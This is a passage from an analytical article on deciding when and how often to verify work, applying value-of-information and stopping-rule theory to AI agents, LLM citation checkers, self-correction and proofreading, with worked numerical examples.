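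In both experiments the strong verifier had access to the correct answers, which a real user would not have. The human reviewer or test suite used in its place would make mistakes. The error targets also hold only on average over all questions, so a system could meet them while accepting far too many wrong answers on one topic.

### When the stakes are too high to check

Wang and colleagues prove that as errors become more harmful, the best choice for an agent with a noisy check can change from acting at once, to verifying first, to declining without verifying.

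The proposition covers an agent with one stored fact, which is false with probability p, and one verifier. The agent can act on the fact or decline to act and take a fixed penalty. The verifier is right more than half the time, and is equally reliable whether the fact is true or false. Only the loss from acting on a false fact varies.

Take p = 0.2 and c = 4 from the running example, with a penalty of 30 for declining and a verifier that is right 90% of the time. A confirmation lowers the error probability to about 0.027, and a refutation raises it to about 0.69. The best choice then depends on the loss as follows:

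| Loss from acting on a false fact | Best choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 43 | Act | Even after a refutation, acting has an expected loss below 30 |
| 43 to 66 | Act | A refutation would change the decision, but the check is worth less than 4 |
| 66 to 910 | Verify | The check is worth more than 4 |
| 910 to 1,110 | Decline | A confirmation would change the decision, but the check is worth less than 4 |
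| Above 1,110 | Decline | Even after a confirmation, acting has an expected loss above 30 |

The result depends on the verifier being imperfect and its cost being low enough, as the proposition requires. A perfect verifier would still be worth 24 (the penalty times 1 − p) however high the stakes, so verifying would remain the best choice if it cost less than that. If the 90% verifier cost more than about 19, verifying would never be best, and the agent would go straight from acting to declining as the loss rose.

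The gate that Wang and colleagues built from this idea also caps the expected loss and the probability of harm, which the proposition does not. To test how the gate responds to stakes, they changed only the size of the loss, keeping the action and the stored facts fixed, and ran 500 cases at each of three levels. The gate verified in none of the low-loss cases, 15.8% of the medium-loss cases and 62.8% of the high-loss cases. It never acted harmfully at the high level, while a version that ignored the size of the loss did so in 64.2% of cases. But at the medium level the gate itself acted harmfully in 64.2% of cases, so taking the loss into account made no difference there.

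In ToolSandbox, the gate used less verification partly because it reconsidered after each result. Compared with a static policy that had the same information but chose its checks in advance, the gate used 34% less verification and completed slightly more tasks (73.9% against 72.3%). It also acted in more cases (44.2% against 38.8%). With a different language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it used 59% less verification but acted in fewer cases than the static policy (39.6% against 45.3%).

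The gate also had to look more than one check ahead. Sometimes neither of two checks would change the decision alone, but both together would. An agent that values each check separately would then run neither. On the development data, a version of the gate that looked only one check ahead let through 17% of safe actions. When it also evaluated pairs of checks, it let through all of them, and its average spending on verification rose from 0.06 to 1.21.

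The results were less favourable in AppWorld, a simulated environment of everyday apps. Wang and colleagues transferred only the system's decision rule, not the parts that work out which facts an action depends on. They ran each of 100 tasks twice, once with accurate memories and once with outdated ones.

| Policy | Tasks completed | Rate of harm | Average verification cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never verify | 35.5% | 19.5% | 0 |
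| Verify everything | 11.0% | 8.5% | 5.60 |
| Static policy | 30.5% | 10.5% | 2.66 |
| Gate | 28.0% | 10.0% | 2.09 |

Verifying everything stopped the agent from carrying out 45% of the safe actions it proposed, and its completion rate fell by more than two-thirds. The gate stopped 29% of safe actions. It spent 21% less than the static policy but completed 2.5 percentage points fewer tasks. The difference in completion is uncertain because there were only 100 tasks.

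Compared with never verifying, using the gate led to 7.5 fewer completed tasks and 9.5 fewer cases of harm per hundred tasks. Leaving aside the effort of verification, this is a good trade if a case of harm is at least 0.8 times as bad as a completed task is good. That is almost certainly true for an agent that sends money or deletes files, but it may not be for one that makes playlists.

### Rare errors and false alarms

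The share of a checker's flags that are correct falls as errors get rarer. *HALLMARK* tests citation checkers on 2,526 bibliography entries, some valid and others with one of 14 types of fault, from invented papers to real papers with the wrong authors. On the main public set, where about 54% of the entries are faulty, DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91% of the faulty entries and wrongly flagged 70% of the valid ones. About 61% of its flags were correct, and that share would be lower in a bibliography with fewer faulty entries.

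Faulty citations would be far less common at a conference. *HALLMARK* takes 2% as a realistic share, or 20 in every thousand. The table applies the measured detection and false-alarm rates to a thousand citations with that share.

| Checker | Faulty citations caught (of 20) | Valid citations flagged (of 980) | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.5 | 49 | 16% |
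| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.3 | 158 | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.7 | 403 | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 19.3 | 468 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.2 | 688 | 3% |

At this base rate, even the most precise of these models is wrong about five flags in six. If a conference rejected papers because of a flag alone, most of its accusations would be false. It can still use the flags to decide which citations a person should look up, since a wasted lookup does far less harm than a false accusation.

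The choice of checker also depends on how bad a missed faulty citation is compared with a wasted lookup. Switching from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Claude Sonnet 4.6 would catch about 9 more faulty citations per thousand but produce about 109 more false alarms, or about 12 for each extra catch. Sonnet is therefore the better choice if missing a faulty citation is more than 12 times as bad as wasting a lookup, even though a smaller share of its flags is correct.

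Giving GPT-5.1 access to bibliographic databases raised its detection rate from 84% to 97%, but the share of its flags that were correct stayed at 4%. The model tended to flag an entry as soon as one database returned no match, and many real papers are missing from at least one database. A better rule would be to flag an entry only when it is missing from several databases.

*HALLMARK* also tests a two-stage system that resembles Kiyani and colleagues' policy. A rule-based program decides the clear cases and passes only the uncertain ones to a language model. With Sonnet 4.6 as the second stage, the system detected 99% of faulty entries with a false-alarm rate of 3.7%. If 2% of entries were faulty, about 35% of its flags would be correct. But the rule-based program and the benchmark's list of error types were developed together, so *HALLMARK* treats this result as an upper bound.

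The rates can change. GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate rose from 41% to 76% on papers from 2024 and 2025, many of them too recent for its training data. Claude Opus 4.7's rose from 7% in May 2026 to 15% in September on the same entries, apparently because the hosted service had changed. Rewording the prompt changed a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. Values of d and f from a published table could therefore be far off, and a user would do better to measure them on recent work of the kind that needs checking.

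### Self-correction as a noisy check

When a language model rereads its own answer and decides whether to change it, it checks and revises in one step. The share of wrong answers that become right is d × q, because the model must notice the error and find the right answer. The share of right answers that become wrong is f × h.

On yes-or-no questions, changing an answer always turns a wrong one right or a right one wrong, so q and h are both 1. Reitich's break-even condition then depends only on how often the model changes its wrong answers and its right ones. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) gives the example of a model that starts with 90% of its answers right, which must be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one to improve its accuracy. Suppose it is only twice as likely, changing 20% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Out of 100 answers,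 it fixes 2 and spoils 9, so its accuracy drops to 83%.

Zhang measured a similar case on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. Llama-3.1-70B started with 89% of its answers right, then corrected 122 wrong answers and made 159 right ones wrong. It was 6.4 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to change a right one, but at its level of accuracy it needed a ratio of 8.4 to break even. Olmo-3.1-32B corrected 21% of its wrong answers, compared with Llama's 35%, but it changed only 1.4% of its right answers, compared with Llama's 5.4%, and its accuracy rose by 1.7 percentage points.

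Telling a model more forcefully to change its answer doesn't solve the problem. Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions for reconsidering their BoolQ answers, and average accuracy fell under all five, least under the neutral wording. Stronger wording led the models to correct more wrong answers, but the number of right answers they spoiled grew by more. In effect, it raised both d and f, and the models had more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct.

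Since 2023, researchers have reported that models often fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) compared models with people under the same conditions. Each person or model answered a question, then saw the question and their answer again and could change the answer. On four-choice mathematics questions, people improved from 83.0% to 88.0% on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 82.9% to 81.5%, GPT-4o fell from 80.1% to 78.7%, and DeepSeek-R1 barely changed, from 94.8% to 95.3%. When guessing a film reviewer's rating from the text of the review, all five models were less accurate on the second attempt, while people were more accurate. Tests with GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 showed the same overall pattern.

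Tao and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly generating a new answer instead of finding errors in the old one. They argue that this is to be expected, since a model can't become less uncertain about the answer without outside information. The lack of outside information can't be the whole explanation, because the people received none either. A second look can help anyone who didn't use everything in the question the first time. The people changed their answers less often than the models did, and a larger share of their changes were improvements, which suggests they were better at telling which answers needed changing.

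A separate check could decide which answers the model should reconsider, but that check can be wrong too. In Zhang's selective policy, a trained classifier decides. On Corr2Cause, a set of questions about cause and effect, Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy rose from 56.1% to 83.7% when every answer was revised, but stayed at 56.1% when the classifier chose which answers to revise.

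## How many times to check

After seeing the result of one check, an agent can usually choose whether to run another. This is a *stopping problem*, in which the agent compares the value of stopping with the value of continuing after each result. The mathematics goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who worked on a US Navy problem at Columbia University in 1943. The Navy was comparing two projectile designs by firing one of each, round after round. In Wald's method, *sequential analysis*, the tester looks at the evidence after every round and stops once it is strong enough to decide which design is better.

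Now apply this to the running example. Suppose each check detects 70% of wrong drafts and never flags a right one. Suppose also that the checks miss errors independently, so a second check catches 70% of the errors that the first one missed. A flag then proves that the draft is wrong, and the agent revises it and submits the result. (A revised draft may still be wrong, and the agent could check it again, but the example leaves that out.)

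Out of 1,000 drafts, 200 are wrong. The first check flags 140 of these, and the other 60 are among the 860 drafts that pass. A clean result therefore lowers the error probability from 20% to 60/860, or about 7%. Each check is worth L × p × d × q, or 56p, where p is the error probability before that check.

| Clean results so far | Error probability | Value of the next check | Net value at c = 4 |
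|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 11.2 | 7.2 |
| 1 | 7.0% | 3.9 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 2.2% | 1.2 | −2.8 |
| 3 | 0.7% | 0.4 | −3.6 |

So the agent should check once, and submit if the result is clean. Allowing a second check would lower the average net gain per draft only slightly, from 7.20 to 7.12, but allowing up to four checks would lower it to 1.9.

The agent should stop once the error probability is at or below c/(L × d × q), which is 4/56, or about 7.1%. Paying the agent for each check has the same effect as lowering c, so the agent stops later. Higher stakes also justify more checks, but the number grows slowly because each clean result cuts the odds of an error by 70%. With a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the agent should stop after three clean results, and with a loss of 10,000, after five.

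### Why looking one step ahead is enough here

The rule in this example is to stop when the next check is not worth running. The textbook chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* calls this the one-stage look-ahead rule, because the agent compares stopping now with running one more check and then stopping.

The rule is always right when it favours continuing, because the agent already knows of one plan that beats stopping. When it favours stopping, a longer plan might still be better. That can't happen in the running example, because a flag ends the process and each clean result lowers the value of the next check. Once the next check is worth less than 4, it and every check after it would lose on average.

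The chapter proves this for any problem in which, once the rule favours stopping, it would keep favouring it whatever later checks found. The proof works backwards. Suppose the agent can run at most ten checks. After nine, only one is left, so looking one step ahead covers everything that can happen. After eight, if the ninth check isn't worth running, the tenth won't be either, so the agent should stop. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step. Removing the limit of ten requires a further condition, which the example meets because finding an error gains at most 80 while the cost of checking keeps growing.

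The running example is equivalent to a search problem that the chapter takes from Chew (1967). An object may be in a box, and each search has a fixed chance of finding it if it is there. The searcher pays for each search and wins a prize for finding the object. In the running example, the object is the error and the prize is L × q = 80.

### Proofreading

A long document can contain many errors, so finding one doesn't end the search. Ferguson and Hardwick (1989), in *Stopping rules for proofreading*, consider a manuscript with an unknown number of misprints. Each reading has a cost, and the proofreader has a known probability of detecting each remaining misprint, independently of the others. Each misprint that remains after the last reading causes a loss.

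The simplest case has the same detection rate, d, on every reading and the same loss, L, from every overlooked misprint. If the manuscript starts with m misprints on average, then m(1 − d)ⁿ remain on average after n readings, and the next reading finds a share d of them. The proofreader should stop at the first n for which

L × m × d × (1 − d)ⁿ ≤ c.

Suppose m = 10, L = 5, d = 0.7 and c = 4. On average, the first reading finds 7 misprints, worth 35, and the second finds 2.1, worth 10.5. A third would find 0.63, worth 3.15, which is less than c, so the proofreader should read the manuscript twice.

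The formula doesn't include the number of misprints already found. Ferguson and Hardwick assume in this case that the number of misprints in the text follows a Poisson distribution, which is a good approximation when a text has many words and each has a small, independent chance of being wrong. Finding a misprint on one page then gives no information about how many remain elsewhere, so the proofreader can fix the number of readings in advance. If the number of words is known and small enough to matter, the number of misprints follows a binomial distribution instead, and the decision can depend on how many have been found. Ferguson and Hardwick show that looking one step ahead is still optimal in many important cases.

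The detection rate and the loss can also change from one reading to the next. In the Poisson case, the proofreader then calculates the total expected cost for each possible number of readings and picks the number with the lowest. *Right or Wrong?* (2016) applies this to a statistical report full of numbers. Two statisticians check the report separately and find 27 errors between them, including 6 that both found. A small overlap suggests that many errors remain. If every error is equally easy to find, the estimate is 45 errors in total. A method that allows for some errors being harder to find gives 64, which would leave 37 undetected.

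Each further round of checking takes one working day. The first detects 80% of the remaining errors, and the detection rate falls by a fifth each round. The loss from each missed error starts at about 8 days and also falls, assuming that the most harmful errors are found early. Five further rounds give the lowest expected total of checking time and losses, 6.5 days. The estimate of 37 remaining errors is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 12 to 112), but across that interval the best number of rounds ranges only from three to six.

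Ferguson returned to the subject in *A Poisson Fishing Model* (1994), a paper on when to stop fishing. Ferguson points out that the same result appears in work on proofreading, auditing and search, and that researchers in one area often derive it again without knowing of the others.

### When two checks are worth more than either alone

Looking one step ahead can fail when a result makes the next check more valuable, which can happen when checks raise false alarms. For example, the noisy check from the previous section detects 70% of wrong drafts, flags 10% of right ones, and again costs 4. This time only 3% of drafts are wrong, but the loss is 1,000.

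A flag raises the error probability to about 18%, which is below the 23.8% threshold for revising. The agent would submit the draft whatever the result, so a single check is worth nothing. Under the one-step rule, the agent therefore submits without checking.

Two flags would raise the error probability to 60%, and then the agent should revise. Suppose it runs a second, independent check on flagged drafts only, and revises those that the second check also flags. Out of 10,000 drafts:

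- The first check flags 210 of the 300 wrong drafts and 970 of the 9,700 right ones.
- The second check flags 147 and 97 of these.
- Revision repairs about 118 of the wrong drafts and spoils about 24 of the right ones.

The agent delivers about 93 fewer wrong drafts, which is worth 9.3 per draft. Only 12% of drafts need the second check, so the average cost is 4.5. The plan therefore gains 4.8 or 4.9 per draft, and an agent following the one-step rule misses all of that gain.

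To find this plan, the agent has to look two steps ahead. It compares stopping now with running one check and then either stopping or running a second, whichever is better. If the first check raises a flag, the second is worth about 79, far more than its cost, and the chance of that happening justifies running the first.

Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, prove that the value of information need not show diminishing returns, even when the observations are independent given the true state. As in the example, an agent may need several observations before it has enough evidence to change its action. *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy* (2016) describes the resulting pattern as an S-curve, where the value of repeated measurements rises at an increasing rate and later levels off. More precise measurements can remove the early,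 accelerating part of the curve. In the example, the agent could treat "check, and check again if flagged" as a single, more precise check and apply the one-step rule to it.

The value of one check can also depend on whether another has been done. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) gives the example of a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella. The temperature and the dew point are each of little use alone for predicting rain, but rain is likely when the two are close together. They are *complements*, because each is worth more when the commuter has the other. A barometer reading and a look at the clouds are *substitutes*, because each is probably worth less once the commuter has the other.

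Trying every possible sequence of checks quickly becomes impractical. As a shortcut for diagnostic systems, *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (2013) proposes valuing selected groups of observations together when no single observation is worth making. Wang and colleagues use another shortcut in their gate, applying the one-step rule until it favours stopping and only then looking two steps ahead.

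Wang and colleagues also compared a one-step rule with a planner that considered every sequence of checks, using 2,000 artificial cases with several verifiers of differing cost and reliability. The one-step rule used more than one verifier in 7% of cases, and the planner did in 38%. The planner's total verification cost was still 36% lower, probably because it replaced some expensive checks with a series of cheaper ones, and it completed about as many tasks safely. Its rate of harm was slightly higher (1.7% against 1.2%), but its total loss, including the cost of verification, was lower.

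Even looking two steps ahead may not be enough. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* gives an example about estimating an average rate, in which looking one or two observations ahead favours stopping at once, but it is better to take one observation and then decide whether to take 40 more.

### Checks that miss the same errors

So far, we have assumed that a second check has the same chance of finding an error as the first. Its chance is often lower, because the remaining errors are the ones the first check missed, and the second may miss them for the same reason.

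In the extreme case, both checks make identical mistakes. The first check in the running example leaves 60 wrong drafts among the 860 that pass. An identical second check passes all 860 again, so it has no value and the error probability stays at 7%. An agent that wrongly assumed independence would think the error probability had fallen to 2.2%.

A less extreme case is a check with a blind spot. Suppose the check can never detect one error in five, but detects 87.5% of the others. Its overall detection rate is still 70%, so the first check is worth the same 11.2. But the 60 errors it misses include 40 that it will always miss, so a second run can find only some of the other 20, 17.5 on average.

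| Clean results so far | Independent checks | One error in five undetectable | Identical mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.2 (20%) | 11.2 (20%) | 11.2 (20%) |
| 1 | 3.9 (7.0%) | 1.6 (7.0%) | 0 (7.0%) |
| 2 | 1.2 (2.2%) | 0.2 (5.0%) | 0 (7.0%) |
| 3 | 0.4 (0.7%) | 0.03 (4.8%) | 0 (7.0%) |

Each cell gives the value of the next check, with the current error probability in brackets. The three columns are the same in the first row, so the agent can't tell which column applies from a detection rate measured on single checks. With the blind spot, no number of clean results can lower the error probability below 40/840, or about 4.8%. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) derives a similar ceiling on reliability for chains of language-model checkers and gives the same reason, that the errors that survive the early checks are the hard ones.

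Tierney (1983), in *The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading*, had raised this problem for models that use one detection rate for every misprint. Most readers will spot "adn" or "hte" far more easily than a misspelling in a long German journal title, and an error in a cross-reference between equations is harder still. Tierney calculated how many misprints would remain if the detection rate varied from one misprint to another around an average of 75% or 90%. After four readings, between about 3 and 22 times as many misprints remained as the constant-rate model predicts. The largest ratio came with the 90% average, where the constant-rate model predicts almost no remaining misprints, so a few hard ones raise the ratio sharply.

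Tierney suggests grouping errors that are about equally hard to find and counting each group separately. Distributed Proofreaders' *Confidence in Page Algorithm*, from a volunteer project that turns printed books into electronic texts, also proposes changing Ferguson and Hardwick's method to allow for misprints that are harder to detect.

Language models seem to share blind spots with themselves and with each other. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* cites a 2025 experiment by Tsui in which 14 openly available models missed 64.5% of their own errors when checking their work, but caught the same errors when someone else presented them. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites a comparison of over 350 models in which, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they picked at random among the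 three wrong answers to a four-choice question, they would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. However, this comparison measured errors in answering, and two models that make the same mistake could still differ in how well they spot it in someone else's work.

A different check, even a weaker one, can therefore be a better second check than a repeat of the first. After one clean result in the blind-spot case, running the same check again is worth 1.6, while an unrelated check with a 40% chance of detecting any given error is worth 2.2. Neither is worth running at a cost of 4. If the loss were 200 instead of 100, the repeat would be worth 3.3 and the unrelated check 4.5, so only the unrelated check would be worth running.

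*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) also recommends choosing a checker whose errors are unrelated to those of the model it checks. But it finds that such a checker can still have blind spots for a second reason. A strong model's errors tend to be subtle, so a much weaker checker misses more of them even if the two models have nothing in common. As the model doing the work improves, its old checker may catch a smaller share of its errors.

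### How thorough a check should be

Instead of checking again, the agent could run a more thorough check in the first place. Suppose it can choose among three checks in the running example, none of which raises false alarms:

| Check | Detection rate | Cost | Value | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 40% | 1 | 6.4 | 5.4 |
| Standard | 70% | 4 | 11.2 | 7.2 |
| Thorough | 90% | 8 | 14.4 | 6.4 |

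Moving from the quick check to the standard one adds 4.8 in value for 3 in cost, so it is worthwhile. Moving from standard to thorough adds only 3.2 in value for 4 in cost, so the agent should stop at the standard check, even though the thorough check has a positive net value.

Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, derive this kind of incremental rule for a series of agents that each build on the previous one's output. An agent's input is wrong with probability μ, and a check catches a wrong input with a probability that depends on how thorough it is. The agent may also make a new error of its own, with probability g. Moving up one level of thoroughness is worthwhile if

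extra cost ≤ L × (1 − g) × μ × extra detection rate.

The factor (1 − g) corresponds to the repair rate in the running example, because catching a wrong input helps only if the agent doesn't then make a new error.

Comparing only neighbouring levels can mislead, just as looking only one step ahead can. If the standard check cost 6.5 instead of 4, moving up to it from the quick check would add 4.8 in value but 5.5 in cost. The thorough check would still have a net value of 6.4, compared with 5.4 for the quick one. The agent should compare the net values of all the levels unless each step up gives less extra detection per unit of cost than the one before.

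The choice between one thorough check and two standard ones depends on blind spots. If the standard checks miss errors independently, running a second one when the first finds nothing has a net value of 7.1, compared with 6.4 for the thorough check. With the blind spot described above, the net value of the two standard checks falls to 5.2, and the thorough check is better if it does detect 90% of all errors.

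The right level of checking can also differ from one piece of work to the next. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) proposes an algorithm that chooses among several verifiers for each answer and learns which one to use from occasional access to the truth. Always choosing the cheapest verifier keeps spending low but may lead to more mistakes.

Anand and Singh's rule also holds μ fixed, which is reasonable for a single check but not for a policy that every agent in the series follows, because more thorough checks early on mean fewer wrong inputs later. In a long series, the share of wrong outputs settles at g/(g + r − g × r), where r is the detection rate. With g = 0.1, raising r from 20% to 60% lowers that share from 36% to 16%. At a loss of 100 per wrong output, the change is worth about 20 per output. Under the incremental rule, with μ held at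 36%, it would be worth only 13, so an agent using that rule would wrongly reject an upgrade that costs 15. These figures assume that the agents' errors are independent, and Anand and Singh tested the formulas mainly on simulations that make the same assumption. If the agents share a model, a check could miss the same errors that the agents pass on to each other.

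## Objections to the criterion

The case for checking when, and only when, the value of information exceeds the cost rests on five premises:

1. The agent should choose the option with the highest expected value.
2. A check gives the agent evidence about whether the work is right.
3. The agent can work out what that evidence is worth.
4. The agent knows its error probability.
5. The only benefit of a check is a better decision about the work in hand.

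Each premise is open to an objection, and some of the objections do more damage than others.

### Agents who avoid risk

By expected value, a 1% chance of losing 1,000 is as bad as a certain loss of 10. Many people would rather lose the 10, and some philosophers think this preference can be rational. Buchak (2010), in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, argues that it can then also be rational to decline evidence. Any check might mislead, for example by passing a wrong draft that the agent would otherwise have withheld. The gains from accurate results always make up for this risk if the agent maximises expected value, but they may not if the agent gives extra weight to bad outcomes.

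In *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (2019), Campbell-Moore and Salow set out the theory that Buchak developed. To value a gamble, the agent starts with the value of the worst possible outcome. The agent then adds the increase in value at each step up to a better outcome, multiplied by r(x), where x is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(x) = x, the total is the ordinary expected value. Campbell-Moore and Salow mostly use r(x) = x², so an improvement with a 50% chance counts for only 25% of its size.

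In one example, an agent holds a ticket in a 100-ticket lottery and can take either $1,000 for certain or a gamble that pays nothing if the ticket is number 1, $2,000 if it is 2 to 11, and $1,000 otherwise. With r(x) = x², the gamble is worth 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.1² × 1,000, or about $990, so the agent takes the certain $1,000.

Now suppose the agent can find out for free whether its ticket is one of the first 11. If it is, the gamble offers a 10 in 11 chance of $2,000, which is worth about $1,653 to this agent, so it would gamble. If the ticket is one of the other 89, both options pay $1,000. Looking first therefore leads to the same payments as the gamble, which the agent values at $10 less than the certain $1,000, so it would rather not look.

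This cannot happen in the running example, because a delivered draft is either right or wrong. With only two outcomes, the agent prefers whichever plan has the higher chance of the good one, however much weight it gives to the bad one. A free check never lowers that chance, because the agent can always ignore the result. Risk aversion is a reason to check more in this example. With r(x) = x², it raises the value of a perfect check at p = 0.2 from 16 to 28, and lowers the p above which the check is worth its cost of 4 from 0.05 to about 0.025.

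A third outcome can reverse this. Suppose an agent that maximises expected value can't repair errors but can withdraw a draft for a loss of 30, and a free check detects 50% of wrong drafts and flags 25% of right ones. Without the check, the agent would submit everything, for an average of −20. With it, the agent would withdraw the flagged drafts and average −19, so the check is worth 1.

The risk-avoiding agent values submitting at −36, so without the check it would withdraw everything at −30. After a pass it would submit. Seen in advance, running the check therefore means a 10% chance of delivering wrong work, a 30% chance of withdrawing and a 60% chance of delivering right work. The agent values this plan at

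−100 + 0.9² × 70 + 0.6² × 30 = −32.5,

which is worse than −30. It would decline a free check that the criterion tells it to run.

The problem extends beyond Buchak's theory. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, traces it to the *sure-thing principle*: if you would prefer one option to another however a question turned out, you should prefer it before you know the answer. According to Campbell-Moore and Salow, Peter Wakker proved in 1988 that any theory that allows violations of this principle will sometimes favour avoiding free evidence.

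Wakker's proof assumes that the agent predicts what it will choose after seeing the evidence and can't commit itself to choosing otherwise. An agent that could stick to a plan would resolve to withdraw the draft whatever the check found, and the check would then do no harm. Campbell-Moore and Salow call this defence of gathering evidence somewhat trivial. It also gives the criterion little support, because a check has no value if the agent has resolved to ignore it.

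*Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* (Pettigrew, 2020) argues that orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can. If so, these agents maximise expected utility once the utilities describe what they care about, which may save the first premise. But an agent with the same preferences would presumably still decline the same check, and Pettigrew's argument doesn't show that the agent should make it.

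### Checks that bring no new evidence

People find mistakes by rereading proofs and redoing sums, as they did on the mathematics questions in Tao and colleagues' experiment. But in standard Bayesian theory, these checks have no value of information, because a rational agent is already certain of every logical truth and rereading a proof gives the reader no new information about the world.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald dealt with this objection in 1991 by treating computation as an action with a cost. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) describes the *value of computation* as the expected improvement in the agent's decision if it runs a computation and then continues in the best way, minus the cost of all the computations involved. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act.

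Nicholas Hay and colleagues turned this into a formal decision problem in 2012. It has four parts:

- The states are the agent's possible beliefs.
- The actions are the available computations, plus one that ends deliberation.
- Each computation moves the agent from one belief to another with some probability.
- Each computation costs something, and stopping earns the expected value of the best action given the current belief.

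Suppose that rereading is a perfect check in the running example. The agent starts with p = 0.2, and rereading lowers its payoff by 4. With probability 0.2, rereading moves the agent to p = 1, and it revises for an expected value of −20. With probability 0.8, rereading moves it to p = 0, and it submits for 0. The average is −4, or −8 after subtracting the 4 for rereading, compared with −20 for stopping at once. The value of computation is therefore 12, the same as the net value of the perfect check. The arithmetic doesn't depend on whether the signal comes from the world or from the agent's own reasoning.

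This still leaves the question of how a rational agent can be unsure about logic. Pettigrew (2024) adopts Ian Hacking's 1967 proposal to let the agent treat logically impossible situations as possible until it has ruled them out. Pettigrew's example is a student who has to decide whether a formula is true in all four rows of a truth table. There are 16 ways to fill in the last column, and only one has "true" in every row. A student who considers all 16 equally likely starts with a probability of 1/16 that the formula is always true. Each row that comes out true doubles this, to 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and finally 1. Working out a row has the same effect on the student's beliefs as observing a fact.

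The agent can then compare reasoning with gathering evidence. In another of Pettigrew's cases, a glazier is counting the windows of the Chrysler Building for a bid when she overhears which way Madison Avenue runs. She could work out from this which way Park Avenue runs, but she would have to stop counting, and the count is worth more to her. If she instead overheard somebody describing the symptoms of a stroke, she should stop and think about what the symptoms meant.

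Some second looks restore evidence that the agent has lost. Pettigrew describes a traveller who packed a bottle of hot sauce three days ago. Seeing it in the bag justified 99% confidence then, but the memory justifies only 90% now. The probability of error, p, has therefore risen from 0.01 to 0.1. At the running example's loss and repair rate, this increases the value of a perfect check from 0.8 to 8, so a check that wasn't worth running on the day of packing is worth running now.

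Extending the criterion to computation weakens the guarantee that free information can't hurt. The proof assumes an ideal agent, whose updated probabilities must, on average, equal its original ones. An agent that reasons badly may become more confident with every rereading, whether or not the work is right. Similarly, Callaway and colleagues' value for stopping matches the agent's actual average reward only if the agent's model is unbiased.

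### Working out the value

Calculating the value of a check takes effort too. If the agent first decides whether the calculation is worth doing, that decision also takes effort, and so on without end.

The amounts at stake usually shrink quickly, though. Suppose half of all drafts have p = 0.2 and half have p = 0.02, and the agent has to study a draft to find out which kind it is. Perfectly checking every draft has an average net value of (12 − 2.4)/2 = 4.8. Studying each draft first would raise that average by 1.2, because the agent could skip the checks that lose 2.4. If studying a draft costs more than 1.2, the agent should check everything. Deciding case by case whether to study a draft could save even less.

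This doesn't end the regress in principle, because the agent would need a further calculation to know how little is at stake. But the criterion determines which checks are worth running, and the agent doesn't have to find them by calculation. Pettigrew (2024) makes the same point about decision theory in general, which can be used to evaluate choices that nobody made consciously, including those of an animal or an algorithm. A habit of always testing code before submitting it can satisfy the criterion even if the programmer has never heard of expected value.

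Choosing a good habit can itself be hard when there are many possible checks. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, prove this for three kinds of decision about what to compute or investigate.

Conitzer and Sandholm show that dividing computing time among several problems is NP-complete, even if the benefit of each extra hour can be predicted perfectly. In practice, no known method solves every case in a time that stays manageable as the number of problems grows. In their example, a newspaper company has until 5 a.m. to improve its delivery routes in three cities. With five hours, the most it can save is 2.5, for instance by spending three hours on one city and two on another. With six hours, it should spend all six on the third city and save 4. Because one extra hour changes the whole plan, the company can't find the best plan by adding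 an hour at a time. The problem becomes tractable if each extra hour spent on a city saves no more than the hour before.

The difficulty can also come from not knowing what a test will show. For example, a robot can dig at one of three sites, which may hold gold, silver or copper, and has five units of time for tests. It should test for silver first. If there is silver, only gold would be better, so it should test for gold next. If there isn't, it should test for copper, which is less valuable than gold but much more likely to be there. Choosing the best first test is NP-hard in general, even when each site allows only one test with two possible results. Choosing tests to identify the state of the world is, in general, even harder.

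These results are about the worst cases of problems with many options. They rule out a general method that quickly finds the best combination of checks every time, so an agent with many checks available needs a rule that is good enough. Valuing one check on one draft still takes only a few multiplications.

Callaway and colleagues show that an agent can learn a rule for deciding whether to think further. The benefit of thinking further normally lies between the value of acting after one more computation and the value of perfect information, which are both easier to calculate. The rule takes a weighted average of these two values (and, in larger problems, of the value of perfect information about the relevant part), then subtracts a multiple of the cost of computation. The agent learns the weights by trying many settings and keeping the one that earns the most reward.

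They tested it on an agent that predicted which of two outcomes was more likely, such as whether a share price would rise or fall. The agent could run up to 29 computations, each of which gave a noisy hint, and gained 1 for a correct prediction or lost 1 for a wrong one. The learned rule scored at most 5.2% less than the best possible policy. It also beat the one-step lookahead rule by an average of 20% in the cases where the best policy used more than one computation. When the penalty for each computation was high, the one-step value alone was enough to predict when to continue.

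Learning the rule took 1.25 million practice problems (500 rounds of search with 2,500 in each) for a task small enough to solve exactly. That effort makes sense only if the agent will use the rule many times.

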